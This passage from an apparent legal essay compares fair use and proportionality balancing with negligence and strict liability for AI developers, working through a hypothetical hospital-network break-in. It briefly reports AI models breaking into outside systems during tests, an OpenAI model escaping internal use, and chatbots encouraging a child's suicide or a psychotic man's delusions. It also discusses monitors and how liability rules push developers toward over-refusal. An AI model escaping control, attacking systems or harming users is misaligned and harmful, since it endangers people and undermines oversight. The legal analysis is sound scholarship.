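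Chhabria considered three kinds of market harm. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but it produced no more than 50 words from any of them, even under prompts designed to extract more. The second was the loss of licence fees for training. He refused to count this because the argument is circular, since an owner loses a possible fee whenever a court excuses a use. The third was dilution, in which a flood of machine-written books might reduce sales of human-written ones. He expected this argument to succeed in many future cases, but the plaintiffs had barely argued it. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), they lost because the use was so transformative that they had to win decisively on market harm, and the record contained no evidence of it.

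The judges also disagreed about whether to judge pirated downloads separately from training. Alsup treated acquiring and keeping pirated copies as a use of its own. Meta had also downloaded pirated books, but Chhabria judged those downloads by their purpose, which was training, and so excused them. Neither decision binds other judges. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that in June 2026 the *Kadrey* authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the divergent rulings.

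### The first appeal

The first appellate ruling on fair use in AI training concerned a search engine built by Ross Intelligence, a startup, to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each containing a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the case.

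In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross for a jury. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025), he said he had been wrong and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. He found that the first and fourth fair use factors favored Thomson Reuters and the other two favored Ross. He treated the fourth as the most important and the first as next, as Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense* notes, so Thomson Reuters won despite the even split.

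On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and its executives hoped customers would switch, as some law firms did. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews her opinion factor by factor. Ross's users never saw a headnote, but the court considered the final product rather than the training step. It found that both companies used headnotes to help people find law, and called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from ten million free judicial opinions, and the court refused to accept convenience as an excuse for using the headnotes instead.

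Ross had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, and Bibas counted the third factor in Ross's favour. On appeal, the Third Circuit counted it against Ross because each headnote is a complete work and Ross hadn't needed any of them.

Five months earlier the same court had excused UpCodes, a company that runs a database of building codes, for copying entire documents. UpCodes had republished a non-profit's technical standards word for word after governments wrote them into law. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* reports that the trial court thought the purpose transformative, the standards mainly factual and the market harm at best equivocal, and that the Third Circuit affirmed. Copying the standards in full was reasonable because the law had adopted them in full. Ross relied heavily on this decision at oral argument, but Sterne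 Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* warned that it might also hurt Ross, since it had depended on the standards body's failure to prove lost sales.

The table gives each court's finding on each factor, where "for" means that the factor favoured the company that did the copying.

| | Purpose | Nature of work | Amount | Market | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
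| *Bartz*, training copies | For | Against | For | For | Yes |
| *Bartz*, pirated library | Against | Against | Against | Against | No |
| *Kadrey* | For | Against | For | For | Yes |
| *Ross*, trial court | Against | For | For | Against | No |
| *Ross*, appeals court | Against | For (slightly) | Against | Against | No |

In all five rows, the first factor (purpose) and the fourth (market harm) match the outcome, while the second conflicts with it in four. Five findings are too few to prove much, but a lawyer advising an AI company would sensibly focus mainly on purpose and market harm.

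The *Ross* ruling leaves open the question that divided Alsup and Chhabria. Ross's engine generated no text of its own, so it couldn't dilute a market in the way Chhabria described, and the Third Circuit emphasized that this was not a generative AI case. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, upheld the dismissal of a suit over AI and computer code. It did so because the programmers hadn't properly raised a theory about AI inputs, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.

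### Proportionality in four steps

A court reviewing a government measure for proportionality asks four questions in order:

1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less restrictive work equally well?
4. Is it proportionate in the narrow sense, so that what it achieves justifies the damage to the right?

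A measure has to pass all four questions of the proportionality test, so a court can stop at the first failure. In *R v Oakes* (1986), Canada's Supreme Court considered a law that treated anyone caught with illegal drugs as a trafficker unless they proved otherwise. The judges accepted that suppressing trafficking was an important aim, but they struck the law down at the second question because having a small quantity of a drug is no sign that someone is selling it. In 1958, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian restriction on opening new pharmacies at the third question. It thought the state could protect public health by regulating medicines more closely, without stopping qualified pharmacists from opening shops.

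Only the fourth question requires weighing. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, proposed a "weight formula" to describe what judges do when they answer it:

W(i,j) = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here i and j are two principles in conflict, such as free expression and personal dignity. I is how seriously each principle would be compromised if the other prevailed. W, on the right-hand side, is the principle's importance in the abstract, which often cancels out because constitutional rights tend to rank equally. R is how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are. Alexy grades I and W as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). R is 1 for a reliable assumption, ½ for a plausible one and ¼ for one that isn't evidently false. Principle i prevails if the result is above 1, and principle j prevails if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the principles are tied and a constitutional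 court leaves the original decision in place.

One of Alexy's examples is a damages award against the German satirical magazine *Titanic*. The magazine had called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer", one of several mocking labels it gave to various people, and later called him a "cripple". A civil court ordered it to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the award and protected the first insult but not the second. In Alexy's reconstruction, the damages were a serious interference with free expression (4). The first insult injured the reservist moderately at most (2), so free expression outweighed the injury, with a ratio of 4/2 = 2. The second was seriously degrading (4), which gives 4/4 = 1, and the award for it stood.

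### The weight formula and the hospital case

Suppose a court asks whether the law may require the $3 million monitoring safeguard. Let i be the security of the hospital group's network and j the developer's freedom to run its business. Losing $400 million is serious, so Iᵢ is 4. Spending $3 million a year is a light burden for a frontier developer, so Iⱼ is 1. The abstract weights are equal, so they cancel. The developer knows what the safeguard costs, so Rⱼ is 1.

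The remaining variable, Rᵢ, is the reliability of the claim that the safeguard would have protected the hospital group. The group's expert estimates that the monitor would have prevented 60% of such losses, so a court might call the claim plausible (½). The developer estimates a third, in which case a court might rate the claim only as not evidently false (¼). The developer could also argue that the monitor interrupts customers' legitimate work, making the burden moderate (2).

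| | Light burden (1) | Moderate burden (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's expert (½) | 2: security prevails | 1: tie |
| Developer's expert (¼) | 1: tie | ½: business freedom prevails |

Two of the four combinations end in a tie. When a constitutional court reviews a statute, a tie means the legislature's choice stands. In a private lawsuit, the court has no such choice to defer to, so the result would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

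### Proportionality in American civil procedure

In American federal courts, proportionality also limits discovery, the process in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other before trial. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure restricts discovery to relevant material that is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges consider the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, the parties' relative access to information, their resources, how much the discovery would help to resolve the case, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

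Proportionality in US civil discovery is a test of six factors with no order or weights, like section 520 of the Second Restatement and unlike the European test, which proceeds in sequence. It would still matter a great deal in the hospital case. Nearly all the evidence about the missing safeguard, such as system logs, test results and internal discussion of whether to pay for it, is in the developer's hands, so the factor on access to information favours the hospital group, as does the $400 million at stake.

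Rule 26 also lets a judge adjust the result. If searching every log would cost too much, the judge can order the developer to produce only one month of them. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent must answer yes or no, though it can reduce damages if the victim was partly at fault. Balancing is easier to accept when a close case can end in a compromise. A legislature could allow for that by letting the factors determine how much a developer pays after a separate test has established that it is liable.

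### What would carry over to liability

Fair use is a defence. The owner first proves that the defendant copied protected work, and the defendant then has to justify the copying. A liability law modelled on fair use would, unlike negligence, start from the hospital group's loss and make the developer show why it should not pay, much as California does under the second *Barker* route for design defects. The two ties in the weight-formula table would then go to the hospital group. A defendant who bears the burden can still win, as Meta did in *Kadrey*. Meta formally had to justify its copying, but it offered expert evidence that Llama had not hurt book sales, and the authors lost because they had little evidence to rebut it.

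The fair use practice of examining each use separately would transfer well to AI liability. In a single order, Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its pirated library was not. A court could likewise assess each of an AI developer's decisions separately. It might find that releasing an agent was reasonable but leaving out the monitor was not, and other developers would then know which decision was the problem.

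The purpose behind the weighing is harder to transfer. Under *Campbell*, judges weigh the factors in light of copyright's purposes, and the Constitution states one, to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Judges can ask whether excusing a particular copy would serve it. Tort law has several purposes, including compensating victims, deterring carelessness and spreading losses, and they can favour different parties. The developer's last argument in the hospital case might be that its agents benefit the public, which the Supreme Court accepted as a consideration in *Google v. Oracle*. Whether that benefit should count against a victim who never used the agent depends on which purpose the court applies, and legislators writing a new statute would need to choose one.

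Proportionality was developed to review public power. A government must have a legitimate reason for restricting a right, whereas a company can sell a product simply to make money, so a developer would rarely fail the first question. Most courts apply the doctrine to private disputes only indirectly, by reviewing a civil court's judgment, as the German court did in the *Titanic* case.

The necessity question, whether the developer could have achieved the same thing with less danger to others, might still be useful in tort because it lets a court condemn a risk without any weighing. In the hospital case the safeguard cost $3 million, so the court would have to go on to the balance. The tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems are different, because cutting off the internet would have taken nothing away from the exercise. There, a court could find the developer at fault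 without deciding how likely a break-in was or how much harm it might do. But it would first have to decide whether the connection was the developer's mistake or its testing partner's.

### Incommensurable values, false precision and foregone conclusions

Critics object that balancing compares things with no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia, objecting in 1988 to a balancing test for state laws that burden interstate trade, wrote that it was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that without rational standards for weighing, judges fall back on habit and customary rankings. Alexy replied that people constantly make such comparisons and often agree about them. Hardly anyone would deny that a health warning on a cigarette packet is a light burden on tobacco firms and that smoking does serious harm.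 Tort law can answer the objection more easily, because juries already put a money value on pain and lost limbs. The objection has little force in the hospital case, where the interests on both sides are mostly financial, but it would have more if the agent had exposed patients' psychiatric records.

False precision is a more damaging problem for the weight formula. Alexy's scale makes a serious harm four times as heavy as a light one, yet $400 million is more than 130 times $3 million. The formula also has no obvious place for the chance of a loss in any one year. If a court took R to mean that chance and used the hospital group's expert's estimate that the safeguard lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, the result would be 4 × 0.015 = 0.06, and the developer would win overwhelmingly. Under the Hand formula, the same testimony led to a finding of breach, because the safeguard would prevent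 $6 million in expected loss at a cost of $3 million.

A defender of the formula can reply that its numbers are only shorthand for judgments, and that arranging them shows which judgments matter. In the hospital table, the experts disagree only about reliability and the developer's complaint about interruptions concerns burden, so the judge would know which two findings to explain. This seems a fair defence of using the formula to organise an argument, but not of using it to produce an answer, particularly when a small change in grading turns a win into a tie.

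Many lawyers also suspect that judges decide first and arrange the factors afterwards. David Nimmer, a copyright scholar, wrote in 2003 that the fair use factors were "convenient pegs on which to hang antecedent conclusions". The *Ross* litigation gives him some support. Two courts agreed that Ross should lose even though they disagreed about whether the amount it took counted for or against it. Proportionality is open to a similar charge, because a judge who wants to uphold a measure can always doubt that a less restrictive alternative would work equally well.

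*Kadrey* is the best evidence that the factors constrain judges. Chhabria plainly sympathised with the position of the authors suing Meta and expected others like them to win, but he ruled for Meta because the fourth factor required evidence of market harm and these plaintiffs had none. Bibas changed his own ruling after studying the question again. Neither judge would have had much reason to rule as he did if the factors only served to justify decisions made on other grounds.

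Both judges had to give written reasons, which other judges could examine. The Third Circuit could disagree with Bibas about the third factor because he had explained his view of it. A tort jury normally returns a verdict without reasons. *Google v. Oracle* made the final weighing of the fair use factors a question for judges, but the constitutional right to a jury would make the same change difficult in a suit for damages. Courts could instead ask jurors to answer a written question on each factor, as federal judges already can, so that an appeals court could at least see how the jury had reached its verdict.

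## The case for judging developers by a multi-factor standard

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers today, but most scholars who write about AI liability would replace it with something stricter. The fullest argument for keeping negligence is a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. He judges liability rules mainly by how much harm they prevent and how many benefits they preserve. He also values fairness between the two sides of a lawsuit, but thinks a risk as large as a biological catastrophe may outweigh it.

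### Why a general duty suits general-purpose models

Ramakrishnan calls the models behind today's AI systems "polymathic and protean". They are polymathic because one model can write software, advise a patient and answer customers' complaints, and protean because it can act as a chatbot, a simple tool or an agent that carries out plans. The developer of a self-driving system can list the ways a car might hurt people, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't draw up a comparable list. Ramakrishnan argues that the specialised forms of liability fit these models badly because they assume a particular kind of activity or product. The duty to take reasonable care applies whatever the model is doing.

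That duty also applies before a developer sells anything. Negligence law can apply when a thief steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it), when a developer lends a dangerous model to a testing firm without checking who works there, or when a model escapes during internal use, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 before it broke into Hugging Face.

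Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts judge each case on its merits after the harm, so they don't have to keep a rulebook up to date with the technology. They think this is valuable because regulators will probably know much less than the companies they regulate. A jury will usually know even less, but it has to consider only one accident and knows how that accident turned out.

### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

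Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they can't charge for all the good. Economists call benefits that a producer can't charge for "external benefits," and a general-purpose technology is especially likely to have them. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that.

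In the hospital case, both experts agree that a 1.0% yearly risk, or $4 million a year in expected harm, would remain even with the safeguard. Suppose that with the safeguard, the agent earns the developer $3 million a year and brings another $5 million a year to people who pay nothing, such as users of free software whose bugs it fixes. Society's net gain is $4 million a year. A strictly liable developer would lose $1 million a year and withdraw the agent, while under negligence a careful developer would normally owe nothing and keep selling it. But if the free benefits were worth less than $1 million a year, society would be better off without the agent, and strict liability would be the rule that led the developer to withdraw it. The argument for negligence therefore depends on the size of the free benefits, which is very hard to measure.

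Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, answer that the government should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer handles a particular request. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever somebody uses the answer to harm themselves will train its model to refuse too often, however large its subsidy. Only a subsidy for giving specific answers in specific circumstances would change that, and he thinks legislatures are unlikely to pass one. His argument seems right about individual answers. Negligence has a milder form of the same problem, since even a careful developer has to pay lawyers. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

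### Dangerous capabilities and bankrupt developers

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could say which capabilities count. If a model that can attack a power grid unaided is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether the same is true of models that find flaws in sophisticated code or in simple code. These capabilities differ in how much risk they create, so he thinks a court would end up making the same judgments as in negligence, only less openly. A capability's risks and benefits may also change over time. Once many models can attack computer systems, publishing another one might help defenders more than attackers. His line-drawing objection is weaker against a statute, because legislators can draw the line by the size of the harm instead of by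 capability.

He also thinks strict liability gives worse incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a company with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The company can't lose more than it has, so each percentage point of risk costs it only $50 million on average. The table compares the programmes, and its totals include the cost of the programme and the company's average loss from liability.

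| | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Remaining risk | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Average harm to everyone | $2 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Company's total under strict liability | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million |
| Company's total under negligence, if the advanced programme is reasonable care | $60 million | $50 million | $200 million |
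| Company's total under negligence, if only the comprehensive programme is reasonable care | $60 million | $75 million | $200 million |

The company picks the basic programme under strict liability but the advanced one under negligence, provided that the court regards the advanced programme as reasonable care. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But the Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of average harm. A company that expected the court to require the comprehensive programme would choose the basic one, as it would under strict liability. Negligence therefore does better in this example only if the court requires less than the Hand formula. Ramakrishnan himself says that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care tracks the reduction in risk. A company able to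 pay the full $200 billion would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan also points out that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell the executives that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability that argument isn't available, and Ramakrishnan expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence to people who care less about the risk.

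### Why product liability is a poor fit

Product liability applies only when someone sells or otherwise distributes a product, so it would not cover thefts of weights, most accidents during internal use and some free releases. Courts could extend it to these cases, but its other rules would cause problems. For example, everyone in the chain of distribution of a defective product can be liable, so if a developer released a model for free and a hobbyist built it into an app, the hobbyist could also be liable for the model's defects.

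Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability focuses juries on a model's design. Under California's standard instruction on design defects, jurors consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. But developers don't design most of a model's behaviour. Training is an automated search for weights that work, and a developer's mistake may be that it tested the result too little. In the hospital case, if the $3 million would have bought software that blocks suspicious actions, leaving it out looks like a design choice, but if the money would have paid for staff to review the agent's actions, the hospital group would struggle to call the omission a defect in the agent. A negligence instruction, under which jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, covers both omissions.

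He is still open to strict product liability for flagrant misbehaviour, which he regards as strong evidence of carelessness in any case. His worry about juries is somewhat speculative, since plaintiffs in many states can bring product liability and negligence claims together. But he thinks an instruction about design could influence how jurors see the negligence claim.

### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. The first change deals with cases in which a careless developer normally escapes liability because the harm is purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". It arises, for example, when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or when a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child who suffers severe distress.

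The law could treat the model as an employee and make the developer answer for its wrongs, but one critic sees serious difficulties in deciding what counts as a tort by a machine. He would instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care to avoid releasing an agent that does things the law forbids people to do, such as fraud. Courts could draw on the large existing body of criminal and intentional tort law, and on what the public can clearly expect of a safe model.

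The wider duty could matter a great deal to the hospital group. Much of its $400 million loss might be revenue lost without any physical damage, and without the wider duty the developer might win before the court considered the safeguard. The duty would probably cover the agent's conduct, because breaking into a network is a crime when a person does it deliberately.

### The malfunction doctrine in the hospital case

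The second change would make it easier to prove negligence when a model has plainly gone wrong. Ramakrishnan cites a chatbot that urges a child to kill himself and one that agrees with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting against him. A victim's family could probably find evidence of the developer's negligence, but the expense would reduce what they could expect from a settlement and might stop them from suing.

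His solution adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it. A plaintiff who showed that the model had malfunctioned could put the case to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence of breach. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a more aggressive version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

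The hospital group could use the doctrine by showing that the agent broke into the group's network without being told to. It could then reach a jury without its expert's 2.5% figure, though the developer could still call its own expert to argue that the safeguard wasn't worth buying. If the jurors found the two experts equally convincing, the hospital group would lose under the milder version of the doctrine but win under the aggressive one, as it would under *Barker*. The developer could also dispute whether the agent had malfunctioned, particularly if a customer's instructions had led to the break-in.

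Ramakrishnan leaves open how courts should define a malfunction. They could ask whether the model's conduct would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person did it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's intentions. The choice could decide cases like Anthropic's. The instructions given to its models wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. A human tester who believed this might lack the intent that a hacking offence requires, so the conduct might not count as a malfunction under the first test. It would under the third, because the company plainly didn't intend its models to attack strangers.

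How much a malfunction proves depends on how often careful developers suffer one and on how many developers are careful. Suppose the hospital group didn't know whether the agent had a monitor, and that half of all developers install one. By its own expert's figures, 71% of break-ins would involve an agent without a monitor, and by the developer's figures, 60% would. If only a quarter of developers didn't install one, the shares would fall to 45% and 33%. The more careful the industry is, the less a break-in proves about any one company. This is a reason to prefer the milder version of the doctrine, although the developer can produce records showing that its monitor was running more easily than anyone else can.

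The doctrine concerns breach, so the hospital group would still have to prove causation. That would be simple if the jury thought the developer should never have released the agent. If the mistake was leaving out the monitor, the developer could reply that the monitor would have prevented only a third of such losses. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. A court that followed him could let the hospital group's claim go to a jury even if it accepted the developer's figure, but Ramakrishnan calls this version of the rule unusually favourable to plaintiffs.

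### Scrutiny of the people who build models

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) defends negligence because it examines what people did. He says most approaches to AI safety look at the technology instead. The European Union's AI Act sets some of its duties by the amount of computation used in training, product liability looks for unsafe features, and some advocates of strict liability compare AI to a wild animal. Choi argues that this focus on technology lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause.

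A negligence trial would examine how carefully people designed, tested, released and maintained the system. Choi explains that the law would hold an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert to the same standard, so both would be expected to know common techniques but not to use the latest research. The standard can vary with the job, so a court might expect a model builder to know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning, and a training data cleaner to know as much as a school or college graduate.

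In the hospital case, the jury would hear who decided not to pay for the monitor, what they knew about the risk and whether any colleague objected. Under strict liability, none of this evidence would be needed to hold the developer liable. Choi also questions a standard argument for strict liability, that it makes whoever knows most about a danger use that knowledge. If developers don't know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, strict liability only punishes them. He accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for public release should still prefer strict liability.

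The scrutiny may cover fewer people than Choi would like. Employers share liability for their employees' negligence, but he warns that AI companies might outsource much of the work to independent contractors and disclaim responsibility for it.

### The administration's preference for existing law

In autumn 2026 senior figures in and around the Trump administration also argued for relying on liability, though for other reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to slow down and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. On 15 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the labs were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) quotes him as saying that the best way to guarantee safety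 was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". A week later, Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reported that he insisted the government would not be a "liability shield".

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now chairs a presidential council on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them, and he rejected an antitrust waiver and an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thought the alarm about AI was overblown, telling CBS News that it was "becoming a panic".

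The administration's position supports lawsuits rather than advance approval, but leaves open which test courts should apply. Neither Bessent nor Sacks was defending a multi-factor test as such. Bessent's words would suit strict liability at least as well as negligence, and Sacks was talking about a body of law that many courts still don't apply to software. Constantin points out that the European Union also chose product liability for AI, but that its new rules, which start on 9 December 2026, make developers of standalone software strictly liable for defects.

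It also assumes that existing law works. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Weil's warning that existing law might leave nobody responsible if an AI agent did something that would be criminal for a human. That is overstated when an agent damages property because its developer was careless, since negligence law already covers this. It is more accurate for purely financial losses, which are why Ramakrishnan wants a wider duty. The administration has not relied on lawsuits alone, either. Eastland reported that a new White House task force warned developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. He also reported that Trump thought the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

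### Evidence that only the developer has

Victims will rarely know how a developer tested its model, but they can demand documents once a case is under way, and Ramakrishnan sees signs that they will. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before a Google product. OpenAI denies that it was careless and says the model passed thorough testing. Plaintiffs have good reason to seek documents about testing, because proof of recklessness can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant.

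Negligence cases can bring a company's conduct into the open, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a firm's reputation deters it more than having to pay compensation. He admits that his malfunction doctrine would weaken this effect by letting some victims win without investigating the company's conduct. He accepts this because he thinks it wrong to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

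Settlements are a bigger obstacle to this kind of disclosure. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit and four related ones, so no jury decided whether anyone had been careless with the chatbot. Other developers learned that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss, but they learned little about what reasonable care requires.

### Judges and juries without expertise

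Torts scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about automated vehicles, predicted that disputes over fault would turn into costly arguments about "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". Ramakrishnan thinks this fear is exaggerated. A court judging a car's design looks at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the accident rate, and it can do the same with an AI model. Similarly, a court can find that an employer supervised a worker badly without an explanation of how the worker's brain works.

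This is a good answer when the evidence consists of emails and test results. It is less convincing in the hospital case, where the jury has to choose between 2.5% and 1.5% and may reach the wrong result if it multiplies the loss by the wrong one. Jurors will also know that the break-in happened, which may make it seem more likely than it was.

Lack of expertise is a particular problem in weighing the external benefits central to Ramakrishnan's argument. California's standard negligence instruction doesn't mention benefits to strangers. Ramakrishnan relies on judges to account for them by ruling that a developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. But a judge who rules at that early stage has to predict a new technology's effects on the whole community with much less evidence than a jury would hear. Ramakrishnan admits that courts might strike the wrong balance, but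 claims that strict liability always errs in the same direction because it leaves out the external benefits.

### No settled practice to measure against

Choi says that reasonable care works better when a community broadly agrees on good practice. Attempts to define reasonable software development have long failed, and NIST concedes in its AI framework that experts don't agree on reliable ways to measure risk. Choi sees some hope for consensus because there are few commercial developers and they use similar methods.

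Until then, he suggests, courts might judge AI developers by customary care, as they judge doctors. A developer who followed one of several recognised approaches would not be liable even if experts from another school disagreed, unless the practice was obviously unacceptable. Experts would have to testify about the custom, which would make it public. This would give developers more certainty than a reasonableness test, but it has a serious weakness in such a small field. If the few frontier developers all left out a precaution, their custom would excuse them, and courts would lose the power Hand used in *Hooper*.

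Weil argues that negligence fails when nobody knows how to make a model safe, because a victim can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, probably because a jury would be unsympathetic to a company that released something it couldn't control.

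That answers Weil in cases where the danger was serious and the developer knew about it. It helps less when a model has great benefits and a small remaining risk of disaster. The jury would then have to decide whether the developer should have released the model at all, and Ramakrishnan's own argument about external benefits would become the developer's best defence.

### Why Ramakrishnan also wants regulation

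Ramakrishnan disagrees with the administration that liability can replace new rules. He writes that liability after the event is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", partly because the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks. He thinks the United States urgently needs government bodies, or neutral outside experts, with the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the dangers of their models before anyone gets hurt. He would keep negligence as a backstop, because regulators may lack expertise or fall under the industry's influence.

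Van der Merwe and colleagues say that if they had to choose between regulation and tort law, they would probably choose regulation. A company can't pay more than it owns, so tort law can't fully deter the largest disasters, and a claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, accuses some of liability's new supporters of using it as an argument against regulation. He thinks AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but that liability doesn't remove the need for regulation.

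Regulation would also make the negligence test more definite, because a developer that broke a safety rule would probably lose on breach.

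## Factor lists already written for AI

Lawmakers can make a balancing test more definite, without turning it into a rule, by listing in a statute the factors a court must consider. Several texts from 2024 to 2026 try this for AI or adapt older product law into a similar test. Only one, the European Union's directive on defective products, is law. The others are a California bill that the governor vetoed, a bill and two drafts in the US Congress, and an advocacy group's model bill for state legislatures. Some of these texts would not let the hospital group sue.

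### A model bill for the states

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The bill answers two questions that have divided courts by treating a frontier AI model as a product, even if its developer delivers it as an online service, and the developer as its manufacturer. It also bars developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

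The bill defines its scope mostly by capability. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, but anyone who develops or controls a frontier model also counts, however much computation was used to train it. A frontier model is one that can work across at least two domains of human thinking and that could, without meaningful human control, kill or badly injure people or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Falling below the computation threshold therefore doesn't exempt a developer, and courts would have to judge capability case by case.

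Section 7 keeps each state's existing law on product defects and adds three groups of factors:

- control mechanisms, meaning whether a person had a genuine capacity to understand, direct and override the model, and so could have prevented the harm
- safety and security protocols, such as risk management, protection of the model's weights, safeguards against misuse and monitoring after release
- testing before release, which should be reasonable in scope, rigour and independence

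A court "shall consider" all three groups of factors, but the list is non-exclusive and unweighted, and no factor is decisive. A control that operators couldn't realistically use doesn't protect the developer from liability, and neither does following the state of the art if the model fell short of the listed practices. Compliance with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice doesn't by itself defeat liability.

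Judges would probably turn the section's factors into jury instructions. The section is addressed to "a court", which could mean a judge sitting alone, but juries normally decide whether a product is defective, and the Future of Life Institute leaves product liability law in place.

### The model bill and the hospital case

An agent that can break into a hospital network would probably count as a frontier model. The bill would then settle some of the hospital group's dispute but leave the most expensive parts unresolved.

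| Question | Evidence in the hospital case | Does the model bill settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a product? | The developer sells access to it | Yes |
| Did it lack a control that the court must consider? | It had no monitor | Yes |
| Was the monitor worth its cost? | It would have prevented $6 million or $2 million a year in expected loss, for $3 million | No |
| Would the monitor have prevented this break-in? | The experts' figures imply a 60% or 33% chance | No |
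| Can the group recover lost revenue? | Much of the $400 million may be lost revenue | No |

The missing monitor fits the control factor almost exactly. The Future of Life Institute lists real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene for models that work under human supervision, and ongoing monitoring and the ability to halt the model for those that work autonomously within set limits. Unlike the cargo owners in *Hooper*, the hospital group wouldn't need to show that others in the trade had already taken the precaution.

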